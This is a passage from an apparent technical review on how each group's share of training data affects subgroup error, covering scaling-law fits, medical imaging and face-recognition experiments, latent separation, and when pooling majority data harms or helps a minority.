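| Mooc, more than secondary | 0.038 × n_g^(−0.068) | 0.54 × n^(−0.61) | about 0 |
| Adult, women | 0.078 × n_g^(−0.018) | 0.43 × n^(−0.59) | about 0 |
| Adult, men | 0.066 × n_g^(−0.21) | 0.47 × n^(−0.50) | 0.16 |

The loss is the share of mistakes for CIFAR-4 and Adult, and the average error in stars for Goodreads. For ISIC and Mooc, it is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case below a random negative one. Rolf and colleagues list the coefficients as σ_g and τ_g, which the law squares, but the listed values seem to be squared already. Squaring them again would give an error of 0.6% for women on Adult. Unsquared, they give about 7%, which is closer to the 8% or so implied by the error rates that Chen and colleagues measured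 on the same data.

On CIFAR-4, adding data from one group did almost nothing to lower the other group's error. With 2,500 images of each group as the starting point, the fitted curve predicts that 1,000 more animal images would lower the error on animals by 0.7 points, and that 1,000 more vehicle images would not change it. This is plausible because learning to tell planes from cars helps little in telling birds from horses. On ISIC, results for older patients depended only on data from older patients, while results for younger patients improved with more data from either group.

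On Goodreads, data from the other group reduced error nearly as much as a group's own data. From the same starting point, 1,000 more fantasy reviews would lower the error on fantasy by 0.011 stars, and 1,000 more history reviews would lower it by 0.008. Much of what a model learns about how reviewers praise and complain presumably applies to both genres.

For Mooc and Adult, Rolf and colleagues conclude that the total number of records matters more than the number from the group itself. Their curves support this best when data are scarce. With 100 women and 100 men from Adult, another 100 men would lower the error for women by 0.40 points, compared with 0.49 for another 100 women. With 2,500 of each, another 1,000 men would lower it by 0.03 points, compared with 0.07 for another 1,000 women. The benefit of adding other groups' data shrinks faster because the total-data term has the larger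 exponent, as it does for every group in the three datasets without images.

Chen and colleagues report related evidence that one group's data can help reduce another group's error. In preliminary tests, fitting a separate classifier to each of two groups raised the error for both, which they attribute to the smaller training sets.

### Limits of the law

The fitted parameters are unstable. For fantasy reviews, the own-group coefficient is 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69, and the floor is zero with a standard deviation of 0.72. The exponent is 0.020, so halving the own-group term would take 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as much data. The term is therefore nearly constant over any realistic range of data, and we cannot tell from the fit whether the error has a floor or is still falling very slowly. For women on Adult, adding features that reveal sex changed the estimated floor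 from zero to 5.5%. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the estimates literally, and recommendations from their small pilot samples varied widely.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) applied the same fitting procedure to chest X-rays and got even less stable results. For male patients, the own-group coefficient was 278 with a standard deviation of 647. Small changes in the data or the fitting method also changed the estimates considerably. The researchers attribute this instability to groups whose accuracy hardly depends on their share of the data, and they fit straight lines instead.

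Unstable parameters affect advice on allocation less than they affect forecasts of error. In the example with a 10% minority, any minority share of the training data between 15% and 40% keeps the population average of the first term within 10% of its minimum. Rolf and colleagues similarly found that population losses changed little across the middle range of splits, though group losses could change considerably. A rough estimate of the parameters may therefore be good enough for the population average, but it leaves much more uncertainty about the minority, whose own first term falls from 6.7 points at a 15% share to 2.5 points at 40%.

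The allocation formula also requires every group to have the same exponent p, which the fits do not support. If the exponents differ, the best split depends on the size of the dataset. Rolf and colleagues set animals at 10% of the population. With that prevalence and the CIFAR-4 curves, the best share of animal images is about 26% for a dataset of 10,000 and 30% for a million, though the second figure extrapolates far beyond the data.

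Both terms can only fall as records are added, so the law cannot describe cases where more data raises a group's error. Rolf and colleagues found such a case in their own skin lesion images, where leaving out one large study improved predictions for the other studies.

Error does not always fall smoothly as data are added, even when all the data come from one source. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves for many standard methods on 265 datasets and found that about 14% departed significantly from a steady fall with diminishing returns. That 14% includes both curves that rose as data were added and curves that showed a sudden improvement. The share was 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression, but 28% for a simple neural network. These curves are for whole datasets, and a group's curve could be less regular.

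The law also treats all other groups as interchangeable, since a record adds one to n whether it comes from a similar group or a very different one. *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources* (Hashimoto, 2021) proposes a law that predicts loss from both the size and the composition of the training set. Rolf and colleagues suggest adding a separate term for each of the other groups, but the number of effects to estimate then grows with the square of the number of groups. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual language models, measured how much training on one language helps another across 38 languages, which required a 38-by-38 table with 1,444 entries.

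## When does a group's share of the training data matter?

When the number of training records is fixed, including more from one group means including fewer from others. A larger share then helps a group only if its own records improve the model's accuracy for that group more than the records they replace would. Experiments on medical images and faces sometimes support and sometimes contradict many developers' expectation that an even split serves every group best.

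### Medical images

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained neural networks to detect chest diseases in X-rays, using training sets in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. Raising its share from half to all of the images made no significant difference to its AUC.

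Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert. They compared training sets with 0%, 50% and 100% women, using one image per patient because some patients had more than a hundred. Whatever the share of women in the training data, the models detected a collapsed lung better in men on the NIH images and better in women on CheXpert. The researchers also tested models from each collection on the other. Large gaps between men and women appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on. This suggests that the gaps come from something in the NIH images or labels rather than from the training mix.

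Weng and colleagues found that women's share of the training data affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but did not fully explain the gap between the sexes. A gap can persist at every share even if both groups do better with more of their own data. Later papers cite the study more broadly, as a case where performance on women did not depend on their share.

The balance of men and women in the training data mattered less in a study of COVID-19 screening. In *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) tried 11 mixes, from no women to only women, and found slight effects in two of three screening tasks. However, all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the others from a different dataset. A model could partly tell the classes apart by differences between the sources, which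 would work equally well for both sexes.

In some experiments, models were more accurate for a group when trained only on a different group. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained models to outline organs in abdominal scans, using training sets of equal size that contained only men or only women. They scored the overlap between each model's outline and a reference outline. In one dataset, the score for men's kidneys was about 6% lower after training on women than after training on men. But in the other, the score for women's left kidneys was 1.25% higher after training on men than after training on women. Models trained on people over 70 also outlined the left kidneys of people under 50 better than models trained on people under 50 did.

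Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than group labels. In the first dataset, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 mL in men and 69 mL in women, so the men's scans covered a wider range of kidney sizes. This explanation is plausible but rests on few comparisons, and the link between variety and performance was less clear in the second dataset.

The type of model can also make a difference. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of model to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using data from 379 people and five sex ratios. A logistic regression used only age and three brain volumes, and its performance did not change significantly with the ratio. A neural network that learned its own features from the full scans tended to improve for both men and women as the share of women rose. Significant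 effects appeared only when the network had to identify people with mild impairment who would later develop Alzheimer's, a harder task it had not been trained for. Petersen and colleagues suggest that women may be diagnosed at an earlier stage, which could make their scans more useful training examples.

### Face recognition

*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) compared training sets with 89 different racial mixes. Every set had 5,000 people, with 18 images per person, and the task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each of the dataset's own racial categories under four of the mixes.

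| Training mix: African / Asian / Caucasian / Indian | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 13.5 |
| 60 / 13 / 13 / 13 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 9.5 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 / 0 | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 15.2 |
| 25 / 75 / 0 / 0 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 0.6 |

Gwilliam and colleagues define bias as the variance between the groups' accuracies. By that measure the last mix is the fairest of the 89, but it is a case of levelling down, because it is less accurate than the even mix for every group, including by 8.6 points for Caucasian faces. The half-African, half-Caucasian mix has a higher variance than the even one, yet it is more accurate for all four groups, including the two it leaves out.

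The paper's leading example is a mix with 30% African faces, which reduced the variance from 13.5 to 8.2 with the same average accuracy. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, because three mixes with 28% African faces had variances between 9.3 and 12.2. The larger differences in the table are less likely to be due to chance.

Training on a single group gave similar results. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on Asian faces was 71.8% after training on Asian faces and 76.4% after training on Caucasian faces. By contrast, accuracy on African faces was at least 13 points lower after training on any other group than after training on African faces. Faces filled more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training images than in the test images, which may have lowered the accuracy of models trained on those images.

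Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, added data from one group at a time instead of holding the total fixed. They found the same advantage for African and Caucasian training images in the same dataset, even after controlling for face size. In another dataset, VMER, each group gained most from its own data. The advantage therefore seems specific to the images in one collection, perhaps because of lighting or pose, rather than general to the groups.

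### Eleven allocations, many attributes

These studies each varied one or two attributes, so they cannot show why the share matters for some groups and not for others. Alloula and colleagues compared between 5 and 11 ways of dividing the people, images or comments in each of three real datasets:

- MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs
- HAM10000, skin images, where the task is to tell malignant from benign lesions
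- Civil Comments, online comments, where the task is to detect toxic ones.

They added a fourth, artificial dataset of handwritten digits. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random part of the data, then continued its training (*fine-tuning*) separately on each of 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Three initial models and three data splits gave nine runs for each share.

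They summarised each attribute by a slope, the estimated gain in a group's *balanced accuracy* when its share of the training data goes from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. The table shows some of the slopes, in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | Only the last layer fine-tuned | Whole model fine-tuned |
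|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: white or non-white patient | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Chest X-rays: sex | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays: frontal or side view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Skin images: sex | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Skin images: source of the image | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Skin images: random split | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Comments: mention of sexual orientation | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Comments: random split | −0.1 | 0.8 |

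Each sex's share of the training data hardly mattered for the chest X-rays, but for the skin images it changed accuracy by almost six points when the whole model could adapt. The true slope for the random splits should be zero, so their measured slopes show roughly how large the noise is. Slopes of a point or less in the skin and comment data are therefore weak evidence of any effect.

The loss changed about twice as fast when a group's share was between 0% and 10%, or between 90% and 100%, as it did on average over the whole range. Leaving a group out therefore raises the loss more than the average slope suggests, which fits the diminishing returns in Rolf and colleagues' scaling law.

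### Explanations that failed

Three common predictors of which groups will gain most from a larger share of the training data may be unreliable: rarity in the initial data, low initial accuracy, and an unusual rate of positive cases. A rare group needs few examples of its own if the rule learned from other groups also works for it. Low initial accuracy may come from noise instead of a shortage of data. An unusual rate of positive cases can shift the best decision threshold without changing which features matter.

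Neither a group's rarity, nor its initial accuracy, nor its rate of positive cases consistently predicted the changes in loss. Rarity had no significant correlation with these changes in any of the real datasets. Initial accuracy had a correlation of 0.52 in the chest X-rays and 0.93 in the comments, where groups with lower accuracy gained more, but only 0.06 in the skin images. The rate of positive cases mattered only in the comments, where the correlation had a magnitude of 0.95.

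Alloula and colleagues reasonably conclude that the usual explanations are unreliable, but two of them worked very well for the comment data. The groups in that data also differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference makes a group's share important. Comments that mention sexual orientation, for example, make up 3% of the data, and 26% of them are toxic, compared with 11% of the rest.

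The digit experiment avoids this problem. The model classified digits as odd or even, and the researchers divided the images by colour (red or green) and by value (below five or not). All the groups were equally common, equally easy for the initial model and equally often odd, so under all three explanations a group's share should matter as much for colour as for value. But the share of each colour barely affected accuracy, while accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply as their share approached zero.

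### Latent separation

A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers, its *latent representation*, and the last layer turns those numbers into a prediction. In the digit experiment, red and green images of the same digit had similar representations, while low and high digits had different ones. Under Alloula and colleagues' *latent separation hypothesis*, a group's share matters to the extent that the initial model represents the groups differently. If X-rays of a sick man and a sick woman produce similar numbers, what the last layer learns from one also applies to the other.

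They measure separation by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any set of outcomes. It is 0 if the groups have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions do not overlap. Suppose one number in the representation is low for 50% of sick women, medium for 30% and high for 20%, while the shares for sick men are 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is half the sum of the differences, (10 + 0 + 10)/2 = 10 percentage points, or 0.1. They compare only people with the same true label, so a difference between groups in how common the disease is does not count as separation.

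Their theorem concerns two models that share one fixed representation and differ only in the last layer, which the developer trains on data with different group shares. If the distance between the groups in the test population is at most ε for each label, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where both changes are absolute values. The last layer divides the possible representations into a positive and a negative region. Among people with the same label, the proportion of a group that falls in the correct region differs from the proportion of everyone by at most ε. This is true for each of the two models, which gives 2ε. If ε is 5 points and overall accuracy does not change, no group's accuracy can change by more than 10 points.

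The theorem shows that a group's share doesn't matter when separation is low, but it does not show that the share matters when separation is high. Two scanners might produce images of different brightness while the signs of disease look the same on both. The representations would then be far apart, yet a last layer that ignored brightness would work equally well for both scanners. Something similar may happen with frontal and side-view X-rays, which were among the most clearly separated groups but whose share changed accuracy by only 0.1 points when the researchers trained just the last layer.

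The bound is also loose. For most groups in the digits, X-rays and comments, it allowed changes of up to 25 points, while the largest last-layer slope in the three real datasets was 2 points. The researchers also only approximated the distance in the theorem, by measuring it for each number in the representation separately and taking the average. This can miss differences in how the numbers combine. For example, if two numbers always match in one group and never match in the other, the groups do not overlap, but each number on its own can have the same distribution in both. Small samples, in contrast, make the estimated distance too high. Even a random split of the skin images had an estimate above 0.25.

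### Evidence for the hypothesis

The evidence for the stronger claim, that separation predicts sensitivity, is therefore experimental. When the researchers trained only the last layer, groups that were further apart had steeper changes in loss in all three real datasets. The pattern also appeared when they used AUC or other distance measures. The revised version of the paper also reports results for fine-tuning the whole model and training from scratch, neither of which the theorem covers. In these tests, changes in loss were up to ten times as steep, and their correlations with separation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The skin dataset has only five attributes, counting the random split, so its correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

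To test whether separation causes sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the representations of frontal and side views together during the initial training on chest X-rays. The measured distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average slope for five attributes fell from 1.0 points to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have removed the sensitivity by making the representation less informative in general. Even at the lower distance, the theorem still allows any change in accuracy.

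A case study with two large radiology models is closer to how a developer might use the idea. CheXagent was trained on images and text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 on images alone, each with over a million images. In both models, scanner type and view separated the X-rays most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Alloula and colleagues predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data would matter in the same order. Balancing by scanner or view raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. Correlations between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. Developers can measure separation before collecting any fine-tuning data if they already have a suitable model and a sample of labelled cases from each group. A developer training from scratch has no such model, so the method cannot guide the first round of data collection.

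The hypothesis does not explain why some groups do better with less of their own data, as happened with the women's kidneys and the Asian faces. If the groups' representations were similar, a group's accuracy would stay flat as its share grew. It would fall only if the other group's examples were more useful, because they were more varied, better labelled or closer to the test images. Averaging the groups' slopes can also hide such cases. In Petersen and colleagues' brain scans, accuracy for women rose with the share of women, while accuracy for men fell with the share of men. The two slopes would partly cancel, and the mix would appear to hardly matter. Plotting each group's accuracy separately would show both effects.

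## When does adding majority data to a shared model harm a minority?

A developer can often add majority records to a training set without removing any minority records. The extra records make a shared model's estimates less noisy, but they also shift its predictions towards what fits the majority. The model becomes less accurate for the minority if this shift adds more error than the lower noise removes.

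### Two groups and one average

The simplest shared model predicts the same number for everyone, such as the length of a hospital stay. Suppose a developer has n_A records from the minority and n_B from the majority, or n in total. The groups' true averages differ by D, and outcomes within each group have variance s². ERM with squared error predicts the average outcome across all n records.

A share n_B/n of those records comes from the majority, so the expected prediction misses the minority's true average by (n_B/n) × D. Chance variation in the sample adds s²/n. Compared with predicting its true average, the minority's excess error is therefore

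(n_B/n)² × D² + s²/n

With minority records alone, the excess error is s²/n_A. Pooling is worse if

(n_B/n)² × D² > s²/n_A − s²/n

The right-hand side equals s² × n_B/(n_A × n), and multiplying both sides by (n/n_B)² gives

D² > s² × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

The table shows the excess error for 100 minority records, s = 1 and D = 0.2.

| Majority records | From the difference between groups | From chance variation | Minority's excess error |
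|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 14 | 0.0006 | 0.0088 | 0.0094 |
| 33 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0150 |
| 900 | 0.0324 | 0.0010 | 0.0334 |
| Unlimited | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0400 |

The first 14 majority records reduce the minority's error, but further records raise it, and by 33 the benefit is gone. With unlimited majority data, the minority's excess error would quadruple, but its total error would rise only from 1.01 to 1.04 because noise contributes 1 in either case.

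The harm is also hard to predict from the data. The right-hand side of the condition is the squared standard error of the measured difference between the groups' averages, so pooling starts to harm the minority once the true difference exceeds one standard error. A test at the usual 5% level would detect a difference of that size only about 17% of the time. In the example with unlimited majority data, the test would miss the difference about half the time.

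With 100 minority records and s = 1, pooling is never worse than using the minority's data alone if the difference is at most 0.1, however many majority records the developer adds. If the difference is larger than about 1, adding even a single majority record does harm. In between, pooling helps until the number of majority records passes some limit.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, prove that linear regression has the same three regimes. In their model, two tasks share one set of coefficients up to a scale factor, and the tasks can stand for two groups. With p features and noise variance σ², the outcome depends on the squared distance between the groups' true coefficients:

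- up to σ² × p/(n_A − p), pooling always helps group A
- between that value and σ² × n_A/(n_A − p), it helps only up to a certain number of added records
- from there on, it always harms.

The lower limit is the excess error that group A would have with only its own data. For 300 records, 100 features and a noise variance of 1/4, the limits are 0.125 and 0.375. These results hold when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of records, but the paper's simulations with 100 features match them closely.

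Classification errors can follow the same curve. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) analysed a classifier that separates two classes at a cut-off. It was trained on data from a target population and from a second population whose values were all shifted by the same amount. In one case, the error on the target population was lowest with 28 shifted examples and rose after that. They also trained networks to tell birds from cats, adding rotated bird and cat images to the upright ones. Adding slightly rotated images steadily reduced the error on upright images. But when the added images were rotated by 60 or 135 degrees, the error was higher with 20 rotated images per upright one than with fewer.

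### A separate intercept for each group

In the two-average example, the harm disappears if the model has a separate intercept for each group. The model then predicts each group's own average, and the minority's excess error stays at 0.01 however much majority data the developer adds. The small gain from the first 14 records also disappears.

When there is more to learn than an average, the groups can still share the rest of the model. Suppose 20 features have the same effects and the same distribution in both groups, and only the intercepts differ, again by 0.2. With s = 1, 100 minority records and 900 majority records, the minority's excess error is roughly

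| Model | Calculation | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Minority data alone | 21/100 | 0.210 |
| Everything shared | 0.9² × 0.04 + 21/1,000 | 0.053 |
| Shared slopes, separate intercepts | 1/100 + 20/1,000 | 0.030 |

The difference of 0.2 that made pooling harmful for a single average does not make it harmful here, because the minority's 100 records are too few to estimate 21 numbers well. A shared model can therefore fit a minority imperfectly and still be more accurate for it than a separate model. Giving each group its own intercept does not correct for a difference in slopes, such as when a feature raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other.

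### When the added data are noisier

In *Striving for data-model efficiency*, Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022) call it a *negative data externality* when adding randomly sampled training data from some source raises a group's expected loss, with the model class and training objective unchanged. They point out that a developer who knows each person's group can always improve on such a model. The developer can train a second model on the smaller dataset and use it only for the harmed group, which lowers that group's loss without changing anyone else's predictions.

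In one of their two constructed examples, both groups' outcomes fall by 1 for each unit increase in the feature, but the groups' intercepts are far apart. One group has mostly high values of the feature and the other mostly low values. With equal numbers from both, a single line fitted to everyone is nearly twice as steep as either group's own line. Each additional record from one group makes the fit worse for the other.

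In the other example, the same line is right for both groups, but group B's outcomes are much noisier and its feature values less spread out. Adding B's records first raises A's error and eventually lowers it. A single average again shows why. Suppose both groups have the same true average, group A has 100 records with noise variance 1, and group B's records have noise variance 100. The average of all the records has an excess error of

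(n_A × 1 + n_B × 100) / n²

because ERM counts a noisy record as much as a precise one. The alternative is to weight each record by one over its noise variance.

| Records from noisier group B | A's excess error, equal weights | A's excess error, weighted by precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.0091 |
| 9,800 | 0.010 | 0.0051 |
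| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

With equal weights, adding 100 noisy records makes the excess error 25 times as high as with none, and it takes 9,800 noisy records to bring it back to its starting level. The harm can therefore be much greater than in the earlier example, even though the groups do not differ in what the model should predict. This kind of harm occurs only if the added group's noise variance is more than about twice the other group's.

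Mismatched intercepts and noisy data call for different remedies. Giving each group its own intercept fixes a mismatch, but if the groups already share the same true line, it only adds a parameter to estimate. Weighting records by precision is better for noisy data, but it can't fix a mismatch, because no weights can make one line fit two parallel ones. Separate models would end either harm, but with noisy data they would also give up the benefit of B's records. A's excess error would stay at 0.010, whereas 100,000 well-weighted records from B could reduce it to 0.0009.

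Rolf, Packer and colleagues' examples also suggest how to tell the causes apart. The harm from mismatched intercepts grows as the developer adds data, while the harm from noise peaks and then fades. A quicker check is to look at the prediction errors. With mismatched intercepts, a shared model's predictions for the smaller group tend to be too high or too low on average, while noise alone makes the errors vary more without a consistent direction.

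### Book reviews and online comments

To look for these harms in real data, Rolf, Packer and colleagues trained linear models to predict from the text of a Goodreads review whether it gave a book five stars. They used up to 400,000 reviews, split evenly between history and fantasy books. They held the number of reviews from one genre fixed, added reviews from the other, and measured AUC on the fixed genre, repeating each experiment ten times.

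Adding reviews from the other genre sometimes lowered AUC, but only slightly, and mostly once the genre being tested already had enough reviews of its own. In some cases, adding a moderate number of reviews gave the best result. The scaling law in *Representation Matters* does not allow for harm from adding another group's data.

The harm appears only when a minority has enough data of its own. The table shows the effect of adding 1,000 majority records to minorities of different sizes, using the earlier two-average example with D = 0.2.

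| Minority records | Excess error alone | Excess error with 1,000 majority records | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0402 | −0.0598 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0340 | +0.0240 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0105 | +0.0095 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | +0.0003 |

A minority with only 10 records gains a lot from the added data, because its own average is unreliable. With 100 records, the added data hurts more than it helps. With 10,000, the minority's own records outweigh the added data, and the harm almost vanishes. This may be why De Silva and colleagues saw the rise in error weaken or disappear as the target population's own sample grew, a finding that at first seems to contradict the Goodreads result.

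*Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) studies models that reuse what they learned on another task. It shows that the more data the target task has, the more similar the other task must be for reuse to help. More data from the other task lowers the similarity required, because the reused knowledge becomes more reliable. In simple pooling, more majority data instead raises the similarity required, because it also gives the majority more weight in the average.

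The Goodreads experiment may understate the harm because AUC measures only ranking. If majority data push all of a minority's scores up by the same amount, AUC does not change, although many of the minority's members may now be on the wrong side of a decision threshold. The experiment therefore could not detect a mismatch in intercepts alone.

Making a model more flexible, so that it can learn what each group needs, does not always reduce the conflict. Rolf, Packer and colleagues tested this with small versions of BERT, a language model, trained to detect toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset. They started with all the comments about one group (women, men, Christians or Muslims) and added other comments at random, up to 405,130 in total. The additional data lowered AUC for some groups. Making the model wider or deeper sometimes reduced the harm, but adding layers made it worse for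 comments about women and Muslims, even though deeper models tended to be more accurate overall.

This shows that more capacity is not a reliable remedy, but it does not show that the groups' data conflict. Some of the harm may come from fewer passes over the group's own comments, because every model trained for 50,000 steps of 64 comments, whatever the size of the dataset. A model trained only on the 21,006 comments about Muslims would process each one about 152 times, compared with about 8 times for a model trained on the full dataset. The models were also tiny by current standards.

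### Uneven gains in intensive care

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is affected by shifts in a group's scores. They trained models on data from 1,000 intensive care patients at one US hospital, then added data from 1,000 more, either from the same hospital or from another. At one hospital where 86% of patients were white, the added records raised accuracy overall and for white patients but sometimes lowered it considerably for Black patients and patients recorded as "other". This happened even when the added records came from the same hospital.

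In a second dataset, the task was to predict deaths in hospital. Adding more emergency admissions to the training data of a model for emergency patients raised accuracy by 0.8 points for white patients and 2.0 points for patients in the "other" group, but lowered it by 1.0 point for Black patients. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

Some of these changes are probably noise. The tests in the first dataset used 400 patients per hospital, and only about 18 of the 400 at the hospital described above would have been Black. One more mistake lowers accuracy for a group of 18 by more than five percentage points.

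Tan and colleagues trace many of the changes to *mean discrepancy*, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts to be positive and the share that is positive. This difference can't exceed the group's error rate. If 10% of a group's patients die and the model predicts death for 4%, it must be wrong about at least 6% of the group. When new data increased the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to fall. This correlation is partly built in, because the discrepancy is the net result of the same mistakes that lower accuracy. But it also fits the intercept explanation, in which majority records move a minority's predicted rate away from its true rate.

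### Slow learning of minority patterns

A shared model may also serve a minority badly because training stops too soon. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) studies *gradient descent*, which improves a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. If the minority supplies 3% of the records, it has little influence on that direction. Training first moves towards a model that suits the majority. After that, the majority's loss hardly changes from step to step, and only the minority's weak influence still moves the model.

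Bachoc and colleagues prove that under strong imbalance, each solution for the full data lies close to one for the majority alone. They also trained an image classifier on the majority alone, then on the full dataset, which was about 3% minority data. Getting close to the full solution took an average of 469 more passes through the data, although the model's parameters had to change by only 0.6% of their overall size. Adding majority data would make the minority's share even smaller, so a developer who keeps the same number of passes could get a model close to one trained on the majority alone. Unlike the harm from mismatched intercepts, this harm can shrink with longer training.

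*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses linear models and simplified neural networks, and finds that stopping training early can sometimes prevent a shared model from widening the gap between groups. It also shows that the gap can be larger under a shared model than with a separate model for each group, even when the groups are the same size. Adding parameters does not always close the shared model's gap.

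To find out whether pooling harms a minority, a developer has to compare the minority's error under a shared model with its error under a separate one. The gap between groups can widen even when both benefit from pooling. For example, if separate models have errors of 20% for the majority and 21% for the minority, and a shared model has errors of 10% and 13%, the gap triples although both groups' errors fall.

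### How other groups' data prevent overfitting

The main argument for pooling data across groups is that a small group has too few records to rule out models that fit those records by luck. Data from other groups can rule out many of these models.

Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, turn this idea into a guarantee for each group. They consider training that minimises some combination of the group losses, such as their weighted average or the highest of them. Before looking at the small group's sample, they ask which models training could still choose:

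1. Take a candidate model and combine its measured loss on the other groups with the lowest loss it could plausibly show on the small group.
2. Find the best result that any model would achieve even with an unlucky sample from the small group.
3. Discard the candidate if its optimistic result is worse than that pessimistic one.

With high probability, training picks one of the models that remain, so the small group's risk of overfitting depends on how varied those models are rather than on the variety of the whole class. Cousins and colleagues measure variety by the *Rademacher average*, which is how closely, on average, the best-matching model can follow plus and minus signs assigned at random to the training records. A high value means the class can fit chance patterns.

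They illustrate the effect with a linear regression on three groups whose true coefficients differ.

| Group's records | Rademacher average, all models | Rademacher average, remaining models |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| 3,000 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.183 | 0.135 |

The value fell by about a quarter for the smallest group and hardly at all for the largest, because the other groups' data added little to its own. These numbers limit the difference between a group's training loss and its true loss, but they don't measure how well the remaining models suit the group. Data from a very different majority could eliminate the best model for a minority and leave only models that are reliably bad for it.

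Test results show both effects. A simulated classification task had 15 features and three groups, which made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the data. The true coefficient of every feature was 0.3 in the largest group, 0.1 in the middle group and 0.2 in the smallest. Shared models almost always had a lower loss than separate ones for the two smaller groups. For the smallest group, the separate model had a lower loss only at the largest sample size, when the group had about 1,638 records. That number is specific to the simulation, but the two-average example predicts a crossover. As a group's own data grow, it benefits less from other groups' data, while the difference between the groups stays the same.

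In *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities*, Kumar and Cui (2026) varied the minority's share of the data and its similarity to the majority. They used simulated genetic data for 100,000 people of two ancestries to predict a trait from 3,000 genetic variants. When the variants had the same effects in both ancestries, a shared neural network predicted the trait about equally well for both, even when the minority made up only 10% of the data. Differences between the ancestries in how common the variants were had little effect. When each ancestry had its own model, predictions were worse for the minority whenever it had fewer records, however similar the groups were.

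The gap under the shared model also nearly disappeared when the groups were equal in size, even if the variants had unrelated effects in the two groups. This is weaker evidence for pooling, because a compromise between two groups can fit both equally badly.

In most of their settings, models did best on the minority when trained first on majority data and then on minority data, a form of *transfer learning*. *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* (Gao and Cui, 2020), an earlier study of cancer outcomes, also found that pooled and separate models both performed relatively badly for ethnic groups with little data, and that transfer learning could do better.

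### Minority data can help the majority

Minority data can also improve accuracy for the majority. Chari, Ba and colleagues (2022), in *MIME*, replaced some majority records with minority ones, keeping the total fixed, and report that majority accuracy rose on five datasets. They define the majority as the group for which the task is easier, which is not always the larger group. In the US census income data, for example, women are the majority by this definition, though there are more men.

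Chari and colleagues argue that a classifier learns most about its decision boundary from cases close to it, and that a group that is hard to classify has more such cases. If both groups need nearly the same boundary, the model can therefore learn more about classifying the easier group from a record in the harder group than from another record in the easier group. The paper proves this for a simple classifier that is already close to the right boundary.

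| Task | Easier group / harder group | Average gain for the easier group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from face images | light skin / dark skin | 0.72 points |
| Cat or dog | light fur / dark fur | 1.84 points |
| Age from face images | male / female | 0.70 points |
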